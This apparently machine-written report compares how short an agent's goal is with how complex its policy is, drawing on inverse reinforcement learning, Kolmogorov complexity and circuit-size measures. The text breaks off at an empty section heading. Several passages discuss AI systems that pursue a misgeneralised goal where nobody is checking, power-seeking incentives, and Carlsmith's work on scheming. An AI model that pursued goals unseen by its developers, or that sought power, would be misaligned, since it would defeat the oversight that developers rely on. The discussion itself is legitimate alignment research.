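# Simplicity of a goal versus simplicity of the policy that pursues it

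## What is the difference between a simple goal and a simple policy?

A goal is the criterion by which an agent ranks outcomes, and a policy is the rule for what the agent does in every situation it could meet. The two can differ greatly in length. "Checkmate the opponent" fits on one line, while a program that manages it against strong players may contain millions of learned numbers. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, relies on this gap, because people often find it easier to write down what counts as success than how to achieve it. The gap also matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In some arguments there, the brevity of a system's apparent goal is the basis for predicting how the system will behave where nobody has tested it. Whether the prediction follows depends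 on what is simple and by which measure.

### A maze with a fixed exit

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells. An agent starts in some cell and must reach the exit, which is always the cell in the north-east corner. Forty inner edges separate neighbouring cells, and each edge is either open or walled, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible mazes, about 1.1 trillion. The agent sees the whole maze and its own position, and on each turn it tries to move one cell north, east, south or west. (Some mazes cut it off from the exit altogether. There any move is as good as another.)

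The goal "reach the exit" can be written as a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number: 1 for arriving at the exit and 0 for everything else. Usually a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1, shrinks the reward for every step that passes. Arriving after t steps is then worth γᵗ, so the best policy takes the shortest route. The discount is an easily forgotten part of the goal, but without it, an agent that wandered for a thousand steps before leaving would score as well as one that went straight to the exit.

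The most literal way to write down a policy is a table with one move for each position in each maze. It has about 2.7 × 10¹³ entries and, at two bits per move, takes up nearly seven terabytes.

A program of a few dozen lines does the same job. It needs a world model, the part of an agent that predicts the result of each action, and a planner, the procedure that uses a goal and the world model to choose an action. Here, the world model is the rule that a move across an open edge takes the agent into the next cell and a move against a wall leaves it where it was. The planner can use breadth-first search. It labels the exit 0, every cell one open edge away 1, and the unlabelled cells one open edge from those 2, and continues until it labels the agent's cell. The agent then moves across an open edge to a cell with a smaller label, taking the first in the order north, east, south, west if there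 are several.

An agent can also act without a planner by using heuristics, which are stored rules that map a kind of situation directly to an action. The rule "go east if you can, otherwise north" leads out of many mazes, but it doesn't specify an action when walls block both directions. Adding "otherwise go west" makes the agent step out of the dead end and then back into it, forever. More rules would fix more cases, but a list with enough exceptions begins to resemble the table.

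Now fill in the table using the search program's own order for breaking ties. The two agents then share an input-output function, the bare mapping from situations to actions, and no trial in any of the 2⁴⁰ mazes could tell them apart. Yet the table is billions of times longer than the search program. So "this agent has a simple policy" can mean that the program inside the agent is short, or that its input-output function is simple however the agent happens to compute it. The agent with the table has a simple policy only in the latter sense. That its goal is simple is a separate statement again. (How to turn such statements into numbers is a question for the next section.)

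A simple policy does not need a simple goal either. If a canteen serves only soup, a diner with ten pages of food preferences still has the policy "eat the soup".

What it means for an agent to have a goal also depends on whether we consider its program or the function it computes. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, an essay from the AI alignment community, distinguishes a behavioural understanding of goals, in which attributing a goal is a way to predict what an agent does, from a mechanistic one, which concerns how the agent represents and uses the goal. The two maze agents are equivalent behaviourally but very different mechanistically. The search program has a line that specifies the exit, and editing that line would redirect the agent, whereas redirecting the table agent would mean rewriting trillions of entries because the table has no such line.

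### The reward function as the definition of a task

*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), is the standard source for the idea that the goal is the compact part of an agent. The paper reverses the usual reinforcement learning problem by starting with optimal behaviour and finding the reward functions that would explain it. Ng and Russell's reason for doing this instead of simply copying the behaviour, as quoted in Jordan Alexander's *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018), is that the reward function, rather than the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable ...".

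Four years later, Pieter Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, described this as the presupposition underlying the entire field of reinforcement learning. They also ranked the reward function above the value function, which gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect from each state onwards. In the maze, a written-out value function would be as long as the table of moves. "Presupposition" is a fair word, because they support the claim with a footnote of examples in which a simple reward, usually one that researchers built by hand, accounts for complicated behaviour. One example is the minimum-jerk principle, which explains primates' limb movements by supposing that the motion keeps changes in acceleration small.

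What they did with the presupposition is more informative. Their learner watches an expert and assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state. It looks for weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats until no weights give the expert a significant lead. To come within ε of the expert's performance with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to watch

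m ≥ (2k / (ε(1 − γ))²) · log(2k/δ)

demonstrations. The number of features appears in this formula. The number of states does not, and neither does the complexity of the expert's policy.

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells in which 30 per cent of moves failed and sent the agent in a random direction. They divided the grid into 64 square regions and gave each a one-in-ten chance of carrying a reward, so about six numbers defined the goal, while the policy had to cover 16,384 cells. The learner came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, and methods that copied the expert's moves needed far more. Two of those methods used deliberately simple policies, with a single move or a fixed mixture of moves for each region. They never reached the expert's level, however many demonstrations they were given, because policies that simple could not express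 what the goal required.

In a driving simulator, the learner reproduced each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, as far as the experimenters could judge by eye. It gave collisions a weight of −0.08 for the "nice" driver and +0.23 for the "nasty" driver, who tried to hit as many cars as possible. These weights may not reflect the drivers' goals, because the method's guarantee covers only how well the learner performs. Abbeel and Ng state that the method need not recover the true reward.

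The savings also depended on the features. Someone had already given the learner "collision", "right lane" and a dozen others, and six or fifteen weights are a short description of a goal only for a reader who already has those features. Abbeel and Ng suggested that the true reward in driving may be "personal happiness", which is easy to say in English but very hard to write as a function of the state of the road. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that even putting a peg in a hole has a non-trivial reward function when the robot sees only camera pixels. If the maze agent received a photograph instead of a map, "reach the exit" would have to include a way of recognising exits.

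The claim that the reward is succinct is best read as a rule with exceptions. Kathy Ge's course slides, also titled *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, get the wording about right when they call the reward "often fairly succinct" and the policy "typically very complex". The slides add that copying behaviour directly assumes instead that the policy is simple.

A reward function may not be able to express every goal. The textbook answer is the reward hypothesis, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, describes as the view that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose an agent passes two junctions and must turn the same way at both,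 either left or right. If turning left and right earns L₁ and R₁ at one junction, and L₂ and R₂ at the other, the two acceptable policies earn L₁ + L₂ and R₁ + R₂, and the two unacceptable ones earn L₁ + R₂ and R₁ + L₂. Both pairs add up to the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than the unacceptable ones. Recording the earlier turn in the state solves the problem but makes the state larger. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the reward hypothesis among the field's unexamined commitments. A reward function is still a reasonable way to write down a goal such as reaching an exit or winning a game, where these problems don't arise.

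### Why "succinct" and "transferable" are two claims

Ng and Russell use "succinct" and "transferable" side by side, and the two are easy to confuse. "Succinct" refers to length, while "transferable" means that the old reward function still picks out the right behaviour when the surroundings change, provided the agent receives a correct world model of the new surroundings.

In the maze example, the goals "reach the exit" and "reach the north-east corner" are equally short, and they call for the same behaviour in all 2⁴⁰ mazes because the exit is always in the north-east corner. If the exit moves to the south-west, an agent pursuing the second goal goes to the wrong corner, and we could not have predicted this from the length of the goals. A long goal can also work in new situations. A driver's trade-offs between speed, comfort, distance and courtesy may take pages to write out and still apply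 well on a road the driver has never seen.

Judging reward functions by brevity alone favours a useless one. As The Gradient points out, every policy is optimal for a reward function that is zero everywhere. Hardly any reward function is shorter, but this one fits all behaviour, so it can't be used to predict what an agent will do.

There is some good evidence for transfer. Ge's slides describe two later projects. In one, a learner inferred reward weights from driving in one car park and then planned a route through another. In the other, a four-legged robot applied weights learned on a fairly simple training board to terrain it had not crossed before. In both cases the engineers gave the learner a map of the new place and features that made sense there, so only the weights had to transfer.

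*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a reward function inferred under one set of dynamics (the probabilities with which actions lead to new states) and used under another. For a wide class of models of how behaviour reflects reward, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to lead to the same behaviour as the true one, even when the two sets of dynamics are almost the same.

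For example, suppose the maze agent's true reward function includes a very large reward for breaking out through the west wall. While the wall is solid, this reward never affects the agent's moves, and an observer will infer that its goal is to reach the exit. If the wall instead gives way once in a thousand pushes, the dynamics have barely changed, but the agent walks west and starts pushing.

The theorem is consistent with Ng and Russell's claim when a designer writes down the reward function. That function carries over to a new setting because it defines success there as well as in the old one. A reward function inferred from behaviour is not guaranteed to carry over, and the developers of a trained AI system are usually in the position of an observer who has to infer it.

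### The extrapolation argument

The rest of this report examines the following argument. Developers watch a system act in many situations and find that they can explain nearly everything it did by assuming that it pursues goal G and using a model of its surroundings. This explanation is far shorter than a list of the system's actions. Short explanations that fit many observations tend to fit new ones too, which is why physicists trust a brief law beyond the measurements that suggested it. So the system will probably pursue G in untested situations. If it also plans well, it will do so competently, perhaps by means that nobody has seen it use.

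People reason this way about each other from a very early age. In experiments, infants who cannot yet speak infer what someone is trying to reach and expect the person to take an efficient new path when an obstacle appears or disappears.

The argument matters for AI systems because testing every situation becomes impractical even for small problems. At a thousand mazes a second, trying every 5-by-5 maze once would take 35 years. A 6-by-6 grid has 60 inner edges, and trying every maze on it would take more than 36 million years. A system that reads text or acts on the open internet faces more kinds of situations than anyone can list. Developers therefore test a sample and extrapolate, and "it pursues G" is among the few things they could learn from a sample that would help them predict what the system does everywhere else. That is good if G is the goal they wanted, but if G only resembled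 that goal during testing, we should expect, by the same argument, a capable system to pursue the wrong goal where nobody is checking.

Discussions of alignment often divide the problem into motivation, meaning what a system is trying to do, and competence, meaning how well it does it. This division is useful, but it assumes that the system is trying to do something, and it gives no reason to think that a motive inferred in familiar situations will persist in unfamiliar ones.

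Rohin Shah's essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two players of noughts and crosses. One reads the rules and uses minimax, a search that picks the best move assuming the opponent will also play its best. The other looks up its moves in a giant table. They play identically, but Shah says they generalise differently to new situations. If the winning condition is reversed, the minimax player works out how to win the new game, while the other keeps playing the table's moves for the old one.

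This is the clearest short statement of the idea, but it exposes a gap in the argument. "It is trying to win" describes both players equally well until the rules change, so a compact description of past behaviour is not enough reason to expect the goal to carry over. Expecting that also requires evidence that the system works more like the search than like the table. Size is little evidence against a table in noughts and crosses, because a board has at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements and a table of that length is easy to store. It is much stronger evidence in the maze, where few learners could acquire seven terabytes of separate moves. But a learner could still use the heuristics, which are compact enough to learn and may match the search in every maze that anyone has tried. Whether it ends up with the search or the heuristics depends on its inductive bias, which is its tendency to pick some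 policies over others that fit its training equally well.

One can also make predictions about new situations without appealing to simplicity. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) considers all reward functions consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes that training picks one of them at random, with equal chances, so a short goal has no advantage over a long one. Under this assumption, it argues, the agent is likely to have incentives to seek power in new situations. This prediction is vaguer than the extrapolation argument's, because it describes a tendency that many goals share rather than a particular goal. The argument also still requires the agent to have some goal after training, which a bundle of heuristics need not have.

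*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It accepts that predicting complex agents depends on attributing goals to them, examines attempts to detect goals from behaviour and from internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Even if that is right, an attributed goal can still be a good predictor, much as a bridge's centre of gravity is useful to an engineer although it is not a physical part of the bridge. The objection is stronger against the claim that a successful prediction proves the system contains G in the way the search program contains its exit.

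## How can the simplicity of a policy be measured?

The two maze agents behave identically, but one contains a short search program and the other a table of nearly seven terabytes. We can score them separately, as programs, or score the input-output function they share. The usual method gives every program a complexity score, then gives a function the lowest score of any program that computes it. Some measures use only the program's length, some add its running time, and others count the gates in a circuit instead.

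All of these measures require the policy to be written as a string of bits. In the maze example, the string lists the right move for every maze and position in a fixed order, using two bits per move. The string is about 55 trillion bits long and is the same for both agents.

### Description length

The description length of a string x, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that prints x and stops, regardless of how long the program runs. According to Bédard's *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin arrived at the idea independently in the 1960s while working on induction, information and randomness, respectively.

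The maze string has a short description despite its size. A program can loop over all mazes and positions, run the breadth-first search on each and print the move. At thirty lines of thirty characters, the program takes 7,200 bits, billions of times fewer than the string. Since K is a property of the function, the table agent's policy has the same low K as the search agent's.

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than itself. If we filled in the maze table by tossing coins, we would almost certainly get a policy with no description much shorter than the table.

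No program can compute K for every string. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first whose K exceeds some number N. Writing down N takes only about log₂ N bits, so for a large enough N this program would be far shorter than N bits, yet it would print a string that no program of N bits or fewer can print. Bédard presents this argument as derived from Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that can't be described within a given number of syllables. In practice, people put an upper limit on K by finding a short program that prints the string, but they usually can't show that no shorter one exists.

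Conditional description length, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y as input. If y is the search program for an exit in the north-east and x is the policy for an exit in the south-west, K(x|y) is small, because the program only has to swap one cell for another, and five bits are enough to name one of 25 cells. A low K(x|y) does not make x simple, since even a random string has a very short description given itself. The few weights that described a goal for Abbeel and Ng's learner were short in this conditional sense, because the learner already had the features.

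The two forms are related by a chain rule. The shortest description of x and y together has length about K(y) + K(x|y), with an error that grows only logarithmically. So we can measure an agent's complexity in stages, for instance by first measuring the world model and then whatever else the agent needs given that model. Anyone who calls a goal short should therefore say what information its description takes as given.

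### When the programming language matters

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. The invariance theorem limits how much this matters. For any two general-purpose languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

for every string x. The proof is short. Take the shortest program for x in V, put an interpreter for V in front of it, and the result is a program in U. Switching languages therefore never costs more than the length of an interpreter. *War and Peace* was Kolmogorov's example: he argued that the complexity of so long a text is "defined with what amounts to uniqueness", as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts.

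The constant stays the same for longer strings but becomes a smaller part of the total. Switching languages can't reverse the order of two description lengths if the gap between them is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters. Suppose each interpreter takes 100,000 bits, or about 12 kilobytes. If one policy has a description length of 1,000 bits and another a million, no switch between these languages can reverse their order. If one goal takes 40 bits and another 60, a switch easily can. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which deals with very short sequences, calls this a fundamental problem and notes that any given sequence has minimal complexity on some machine. A language could have a single symbol for "north-east corner" and need a page of definitions for "exit", or the other way round. So the constant can often be ignored when comparing whole policies, but rarely when comparing goals,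 which is a problem for an argument that starts from the brevity of a goal.

The constant also matters differently for predicting and for acting. Solomonoff's method of prediction considers every program that fits the data and gives a program of length |p| the weight 2^(−|p|). On a sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions is at most about K of the sequence, so changing the language changes this bound by at most a constant. If the constant is 100,000, the bound doesn't guarantee that any of the next thousand predictions will be right. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) showed that even this weak guarantee fails for AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses the same kind of weighting to choose actions, and that a bad choice of language can have drastic consequences for it. An agent that wrongly expects disaster from an action may never try it and so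 may never correct the error, whereas a predictor sees the right answer after each mistake.

One could try to rule out strange languages by allowing only those that have a short interpreter in some reference language, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that one must still choose the reference language.

### The price of running time

K doesn't take running time into account, so a program that would run for longer than the age of the universe counts as no more complex than an instant one of the same length. Suppose two programs compute the same function. One is a search that is 1,000 bits long and takes 2⁴⁰ steps, and the other is a table that is a million bits long and takes 2²⁰ steps to read. By length alone, the search is much simpler, even though at a billion steps a second it takes 18 minutes and the table takes about a millisecond.

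Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, proposed a measure that charges for both. Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, define it as

Kt(x) = min { |p| + ⌈log₂ t⌉ : program p prints x in at most t steps }.

The search now scores 1,000 + 40 = 1,040 and the table 1,000,000 + 20 = 1,000,020. The search is still far simpler by this measure, because taking 18 minutes instead of a millisecond adds only 20 bits to its score.

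Kt uses the logarithm of running time because an extra bit of program and a doubling of running time delay the discovery of x equally in the following search. Suppose you search for x in phases, without knowing which program prints it. In phase i, you run every program p of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so each extra bit of length halves a program's share of the time. A program p that prints x in t steps finishes in the first phase for which |p| + log₂ t ≤ i, and each phase takes about twice as long as the one before. Kt measures how hard a string is to find by this kind of search, not how much computation a policy takes to run.

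Prime numbers show how far K can differ from what people can prove about Kt. "The smallest prime with 1,000 binary digits" is a short description, so K of that number is small. Lu and Oliveira report that the fastest algorithm known in 2022 for producing an n-bit prime without using randomness takes about 2^(n/2) steps. That running time guarantees only that some 1,000-bit prime has a Kt of at most about 500. Conversely, proving that some sequence of primes has lower Kt would yield a faster algorithm, namely the search in phases.

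Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, built a probability distribution on the same search. A prior gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, and this one favours strings that some program can compute quickly. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that it gives each program a weight of 2^(−2|p|)/t, up to a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, the negative logarithm of the weight is 2|p| + log₂ t bits, which is 2,040 for the search and 2,000,020 for the table. The speed prior therefore penalises time less, relative to length, than Kt does. Filan and colleagues also proposed a variant with weights of 2^(−|p|)/t, which matches Kt exactly.

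The name comes from the low total probability that these priors give to slow computations. Under the variant, all the strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t. For t = 2⁴⁰, this is less than one in a trillion. Filan and colleagues also proved that a predictor using either prior makes only a logarithmic number of errors on a sequence that some program generates in polynomial time (in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the sequence's length). So a mild penalty for time does little harm to prediction when the source of the data is fast.

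A measure can also add one bit for each step of running time. The search then scores 1,000 + 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, and the table scores 1,000,000 + 2²⁰, or about 2.05 million, so the table counts as simpler by a factor of more than 500,000. The two programs tie if each step adds only about one 1.1-millionth of a bit, and the search scores lower if each step adds less than that. With a logarithmic measure, each doubling of the running time would have to add about 50,000 bits before the table scored lower.

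A charge proportional to running time doesn't always favour the longest program. Suppose a set of heuristics takes 50,000 bits and gives the same answers in 2¹⁵ steps. Its total is about 83,000, far less than that of either the search or the table, although its program is fifty times as long as the search program. In the maze, the search has the lower total even with a proportional charge, because a breadth-first search over 25 cells takes perhaps a few hundred steps and the table has 55 trillion bits. The proportional charge changes which program counts as simpler only when the planner is slow and the stored alternative is moderately sized.

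The measure Kᵗ limits running time instead of penalizing it. It is the length of the shortest program that prints x within a fixed number of steps. A limit of 2³⁰ steps rules out the 1,000-bit search, but under a limit of 2⁴¹ the search is the shortest program that qualifies. Kᵗ is also the measure most sensitive to the choice of machine. According to *Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2005), changing the machine adds a constant to K and a logarithmic term to Kt, but it can change Kᵗ enormously, because a program that finishes in time on one machine may exceed the limit on a slightly slower one.

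These measures also have conditional forms. For example, *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (2026) uses a conditional Kt, which counts the program's length and running time but not the length of another string given to it as input.

### Circuit size and depth

A circuit is a network of logic gates without loops. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT, and signals pass from the inputs through the gates to the outputs. *On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives this standard definition and uses circuits to compare the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A circuit's size is essentially the number of gates, although some authors count wires or include the inputs. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to an output, which is how long the computation takes if all gates work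 in parallel.

Limiting a circuit's depth can greatly increase the number of gates it needs, so a function's complexity can depend on the depth allowed. The parity function, for example, outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. For two inputs, four gates are enough. For 20 inputs, 19 copies of that circuit arranged like a knockout tournament compute parity with 76 gates and a depth of 15. A circuit with only one layer of ANDs feeding a single OR, even if negated inputs are provided, needs a separate AND for each of the 524,288 input patterns with an odd number of ones. Zhu and colleagues rely on the general result that, at any constant depth, the size of a parity circuit grows faster than every polynomial in the number of inputs, even if each gate can take any number of inputs.

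Almost every function from 20 bits to one bit needs a circuit with more than 26,000 gates, as a counting argument shows. A function from n bits to one bit has a truth table, the list of its outputs for all 2ⁿ inputs. For n = 20 the table is 1,048,576 bits long, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Describing a gate in a 26,000-gate circuit takes two bits for its type and slightly under 15 bits for each of its two inputs, which come from the other gates or the 20 original inputs. The whole circuit takes about 815,000 bits to describe, so there are at most 2^815,000 circuits of this size, and they can compute only a tiny fraction of the functions.

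This is the counting argument that Claude Shannon introduced in 1949. *The Hardest Explicit Construction* (Korten, 2021) uses such a bound, of 2ⁿ/(2n) gates. The bound roughly doubles if we account for the fact that renumbering a circuit's gates gives a different description of the same circuit. *Separating Circuits* (2021) states the sharper result: almost all functions of n bits need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is about 52,000 for n = 20. Oleg Lupanov proved in 1958 that about this many are enough for every function. So a typical function has no circuit much smaller than one that encodes its truth table efficiently.

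*Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) extends Shannon's argument to circuits that only have to agree with the function somewhat more often than chance. Allowing these errors reduces the circuit size that a typical function requires. The required size is roughly proportional to the square of the margin over chance, but it is still exponential in n for any fixed margin.

The argument shows that most functions are hard, but it doesn't identify a hard one. It also doesn't show whether the policies people care about are typical. The maze policy isn't, because it has a short and fast program. We need separate results to tell whether other policies with short goals resemble it, and the next section covers those.

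Circuit size avoids some of K's difficulties. *A Circuit Complexity Formulation of Algorithmic Information Theory* (Wyeth and Sturtivant, 2023) proposes it as a basis for prediction because it does not depend on a choice of universal machine. It does depend on which types of gate are allowed, but converting between the usual sets is easy. Evaluating a circuit also takes time proportional to its size, so no candidate can run forever.

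Wyeth and Sturtivant's method predicts the next bit of a string using the smallest circuit that outputs each earlier bit when given its position. Whenever the prediction is wrong, the smallest circuit that fits must grow by at least one gate. The number of errors therefore can't exceed the size of the smallest circuit for the whole string. On the million-bit truth table of 20-bit parity, the method makes at most 76 errors. The bound doesn't cover cases where several smallest circuits disagree about the next bit, and Wyeth and Sturtivant have only a weak limit on how often that happens.

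A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, which is a serious limitation when studying new situations. A circuit for 5-by-5 mazes can't accept a 6-by-6 maze, while the search program handles both, given the size of the grid. Handling mazes of every size takes a family of circuits, one for each input length, and the size of one circuit doesn't show how, or whether, the next one resembles it.

### From circuits to programs and back

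A policy computed by a small circuit always has a short description, which consists of a list of the gates and their connections and a fixed program that reads the list and evaluates the circuit. For a circuit with 1,000 gates and 20 inputs, the description takes about 22,000 bits plus the length of that program. In general, the list for a circuit with s gates and n inputs takes on the order of s log(s + n) bits. The description is also quick to use, because the program evaluates the circuit by going through the list.

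A function with a small K can still need a large circuit. One example is the first function of 20 bits, in alphabetical order of truth tables, that no circuit of 26,000 gates or fewer computes. The counting argument guarantees that it exists, and a short program can find it by trying all the circuits, so its K is small, perhaps a few thousand bits. But the program has to go through something like 2^815,000 circuits, and that running time adds at least 815,000 bits to Kt. Kt is therefore not far below the million bits of the truth table, and it largely reflects the difficulty of computing the function, which K misses.

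The short program is slow. A fast program would give a small circuit, because we can lay out its steps as successive layers of gates, each computing the machine's next state from the previous one. Allender and colleagues give a bound on circuit size that grows roughly as t³ for a program that takes t steps, as long as t is not much smaller than the input's length. Wyeth and Sturtivant note that unrolling a slow program produces an enormous circuit. For the 2⁴⁰-step search, the cubic bound is about 2¹²⁰ gates. That bound is useless if the input has only 20 bits, since Lupanov's method never needs much more than 52,000 gates.

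To connect programs and circuits more closely, Allender and colleagues introduced a measure called KT. Allender, in *Ker-I Ko and the Study of Resource-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, explains it as two changes to Kt. First, the program no longer prints the whole string but receives a position i and produces the i-th bit. For a policy, this means answering one situation at a time. The running time can then be much shorter than the string. Second, the time t replaces its logarithm, so that

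KT(x) = min { |p| + t : given any i, program p produces bit i of x in at most t steps }.

KT applies the proportional time penalty from the earlier comparison to each query. A program can always fall back on storing x as a table and looking up the requested bit, so KT(x) is at most the length of x plus a logarithmic term.

Allender and colleagues proved that KT and circuit size are polynomially related. Ignoring logarithmic factors, circuit size is at most about the fourth power of KT, and KT is at most about the square of circuit size. These bounds are enough to distinguish a few thousand from an exponentially large number, but not to rank policies with similar values. If one policy has a KT of 1,000 and another has 2,000, the second may well have the smaller circuit. Wyeth and Sturtivant suspect that the two measures don't capture quite the same idea.

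The theorem also depends on how one counts gates. A reader, Alexey Milovanov, noticed an apparent counterexample. A string of n zeros is the truth table of a function that ignores its inputs, so a circuit of constant size computes it. But its KT can't stay constant as n grows, because the program has to determine where the string ends. In *A Comment Regarding KT and Circuit Size*, Allender and van Melkebeek resolve this by counting the input gates as part of the circuit's size.

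K and Kt also correspond to measures of circuit size. If a circuit has special gates that instantly determine whether any given program will halt, which no real device could do in general, its size is roughly equivalent to K. If the gates instead instantly solve the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, its size is roughly equivalent to Kt. Both equivalences are as loose as the one for KT. K therefore ignores how much computation is used, Kt increases only slightly even for exponential computation, and ordinary circuit size counts all computation.

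### Code length and weights in a neural network

It is not obvious which of these quantities to measure for a trained neural network, whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical weights. Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), complains that discussions of simplicity in AI alignment are often vague on this point, and he distinguishes two meanings. Re-writing simplicity depends on how long the network's algorithm would be if written in a language such as Python. Parameter simplicity depends on how many weights the network uses to encode the algorithm.

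Carlsmith notes that re-writing simplicity is close to K, but it applies to the algorithm inside the network, not the function that the algorithm computes. If a network had memorised the whole maze table, re-writing its algorithm would give seven terabytes of code, while K of its policy would still be a few thousand bits. Like K, re-writing simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Carlsmith finds it unclear when the constant matters for arguments about a network's goals, and he doesn't want to assume that there is an objective simplicity that all the measures approximate.

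Measuring parameter simplicity doesn't require translating the policy into code, and weights are a resource that training has to allocate. Carlsmith leaves open how to count them, and the answer depends on the network's design. If every weight takes part in the computation once, the number of weights behaves much like circuit size. If the network reuses the same weights, as a recurrent network does, a few weights can carry out a long computation, and their number behaves more like program length. A search that repeats one step many times could therefore need few weights in a recurrent network but many in a network that uses each weight once. It is an empirical question which of these quantities, if any, training keeps low, and a later section discusses it.

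Carlsmith also warns against a usage he calls trivial simplicity, in which "simpler" just means "more probable beforehand". If any of a thousand townspeople could be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", and one could call it simpler for that reason. Occam's razor is the substantive claim that hypotheses that are simple by some independent standard are more likely to be true. Under the trivial usage, it becomes true by definition and no longer supports anything. Likewise, in the extrapolation argument, if "G is a simple goal" only meant "the system probably has goal G", the simplicity of G could not be a reason to expect the system to have it.

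| Measure | Charges for | Ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Description length, K(x) | Length of the shortest program | Running time |
| Conditional description length, K(x\|y) | Extra program length once y is given | Everything already in y; running time |
| Kt | Program length, plus one bit for each doubling of running time | Most of the difference between fast and slow programs |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | Twice the program length, plus one bit for each doubling of running time | Even more of that difference, relative to length |
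| Time-limited Kᵗ | Length of the shortest program that meets a deadline | Any time saved within the deadline |
| KT | Program length, plus every step needed to answer one query | How many queries the policy will face |
| Circuit size | Gates needed for one input length | Depth; inputs of any other length; the effort of finding the circuit |
| Circuit depth | Longest chain of gates | Number of gates working side by side |
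| Re-writing simplicity | Length of code for the algorithm the network runs | Running time; shorter algorithms with the same behaviour |
| Parameter simplicity | Weights the network uses for the algorithm | How often the network reuses each weight |

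## Does a short goal make the whole policy simple?

If simplicity means description length, a policy is never much more complex than its goal, planner and world model combined, so a short goal adds little. There is no such limit if simplicity is measured by circuit size. For example, in one family of problems the goal is to set a single bit to 1, but under an assumption that most complexity theorists accept, no circuit of manageable size can do this even moderately well.

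### Adding up the parts

Take three programs. One computes the goal, written as a reward function. Another is the world model, which predicts the result of each action. The last is a planner that receives the other two as input and prints the move for every situation. A few lines of fixed code can hold all three, run the planner on the goal and the world model, and print the policy. The combined text is itself a program for the policy, so the shortest such program can't be longer:

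K(policy) ≤ K(goal) + K(planner) + K(world model) + c

The constant c is the length of the joining code. It depends on the programming language but not on the goal, the planner or the world. (Each program must also show where it ends, and recording its length costs a few dozen bits.)

At 240 bits a line, the thirty-line maze program might have two lines for the exit, fifteen for the breadth-first search, eight for the moves and walls, and five for the loop that joins them. That gives 480 + 3,600 + 1,920 + 1,200 = 7,200 bits, and the goal accounts for one fifteenth of the total. Moving the exit alters only a few of the goal's 480 bits, but it changes the best move in a huge number of mazes. Short descriptions have little redundancy, so an error in a short goal affects the whole policy.

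The world model is often the longest part. It takes eight lines here because the agent sees every wall. An agent that runs errands in a city needs a model of traffic, shops and people, which might fill gigabytes, and a one-line goal does nothing to shorten it. The bound is more useful if we take the world model as given:

K(policy | world model) ≤ K(goal | world model) + K(planner) + c

The right-hand side stays almost the same as the world grows. For a 6-by-6 grid, only the grid size changes in the search program, while the table grows from 2.7 × 10¹³ entries to about 4 × 10¹⁹.

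Almost anything can serve as the planner. A brute-force planner tries every sequence of moves up to some length and keeps the best. It takes a few lines of code and works for any goal, and it can be arbitrarily slow because K doesn't count running time. A training process can also serve as the planner. If someone trains a network with a billion weights and the training is repeatable, the description length of the resulting policy is at most that of the training code, the training environment and the random seed together.

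The bound is only an upper limit. The canteen diner has ten pages of preferences, but the canteen serves only one soup, so the diner's policy is much simpler than the preferences. The bound also assumes that the agent does exactly what the planner outputs. If the agent departs from the plan in some situations, we can add a list of exceptions to the description. In the 5-by-5 maze, each exception takes about 47 bits: 45 to identify one of 27 trillion situations and two to specify the move. A thousand exceptions would take 47,000 bits, which is more than six times the length of the search program but a tiny fraction of the table's 55 trillion bits. So even if an agent fails to head for the exit in a thousand known situations, saying that it heads for the exit and listing the exceptions can still be by far the shortest way to describe it.

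### Search as a compressed policy

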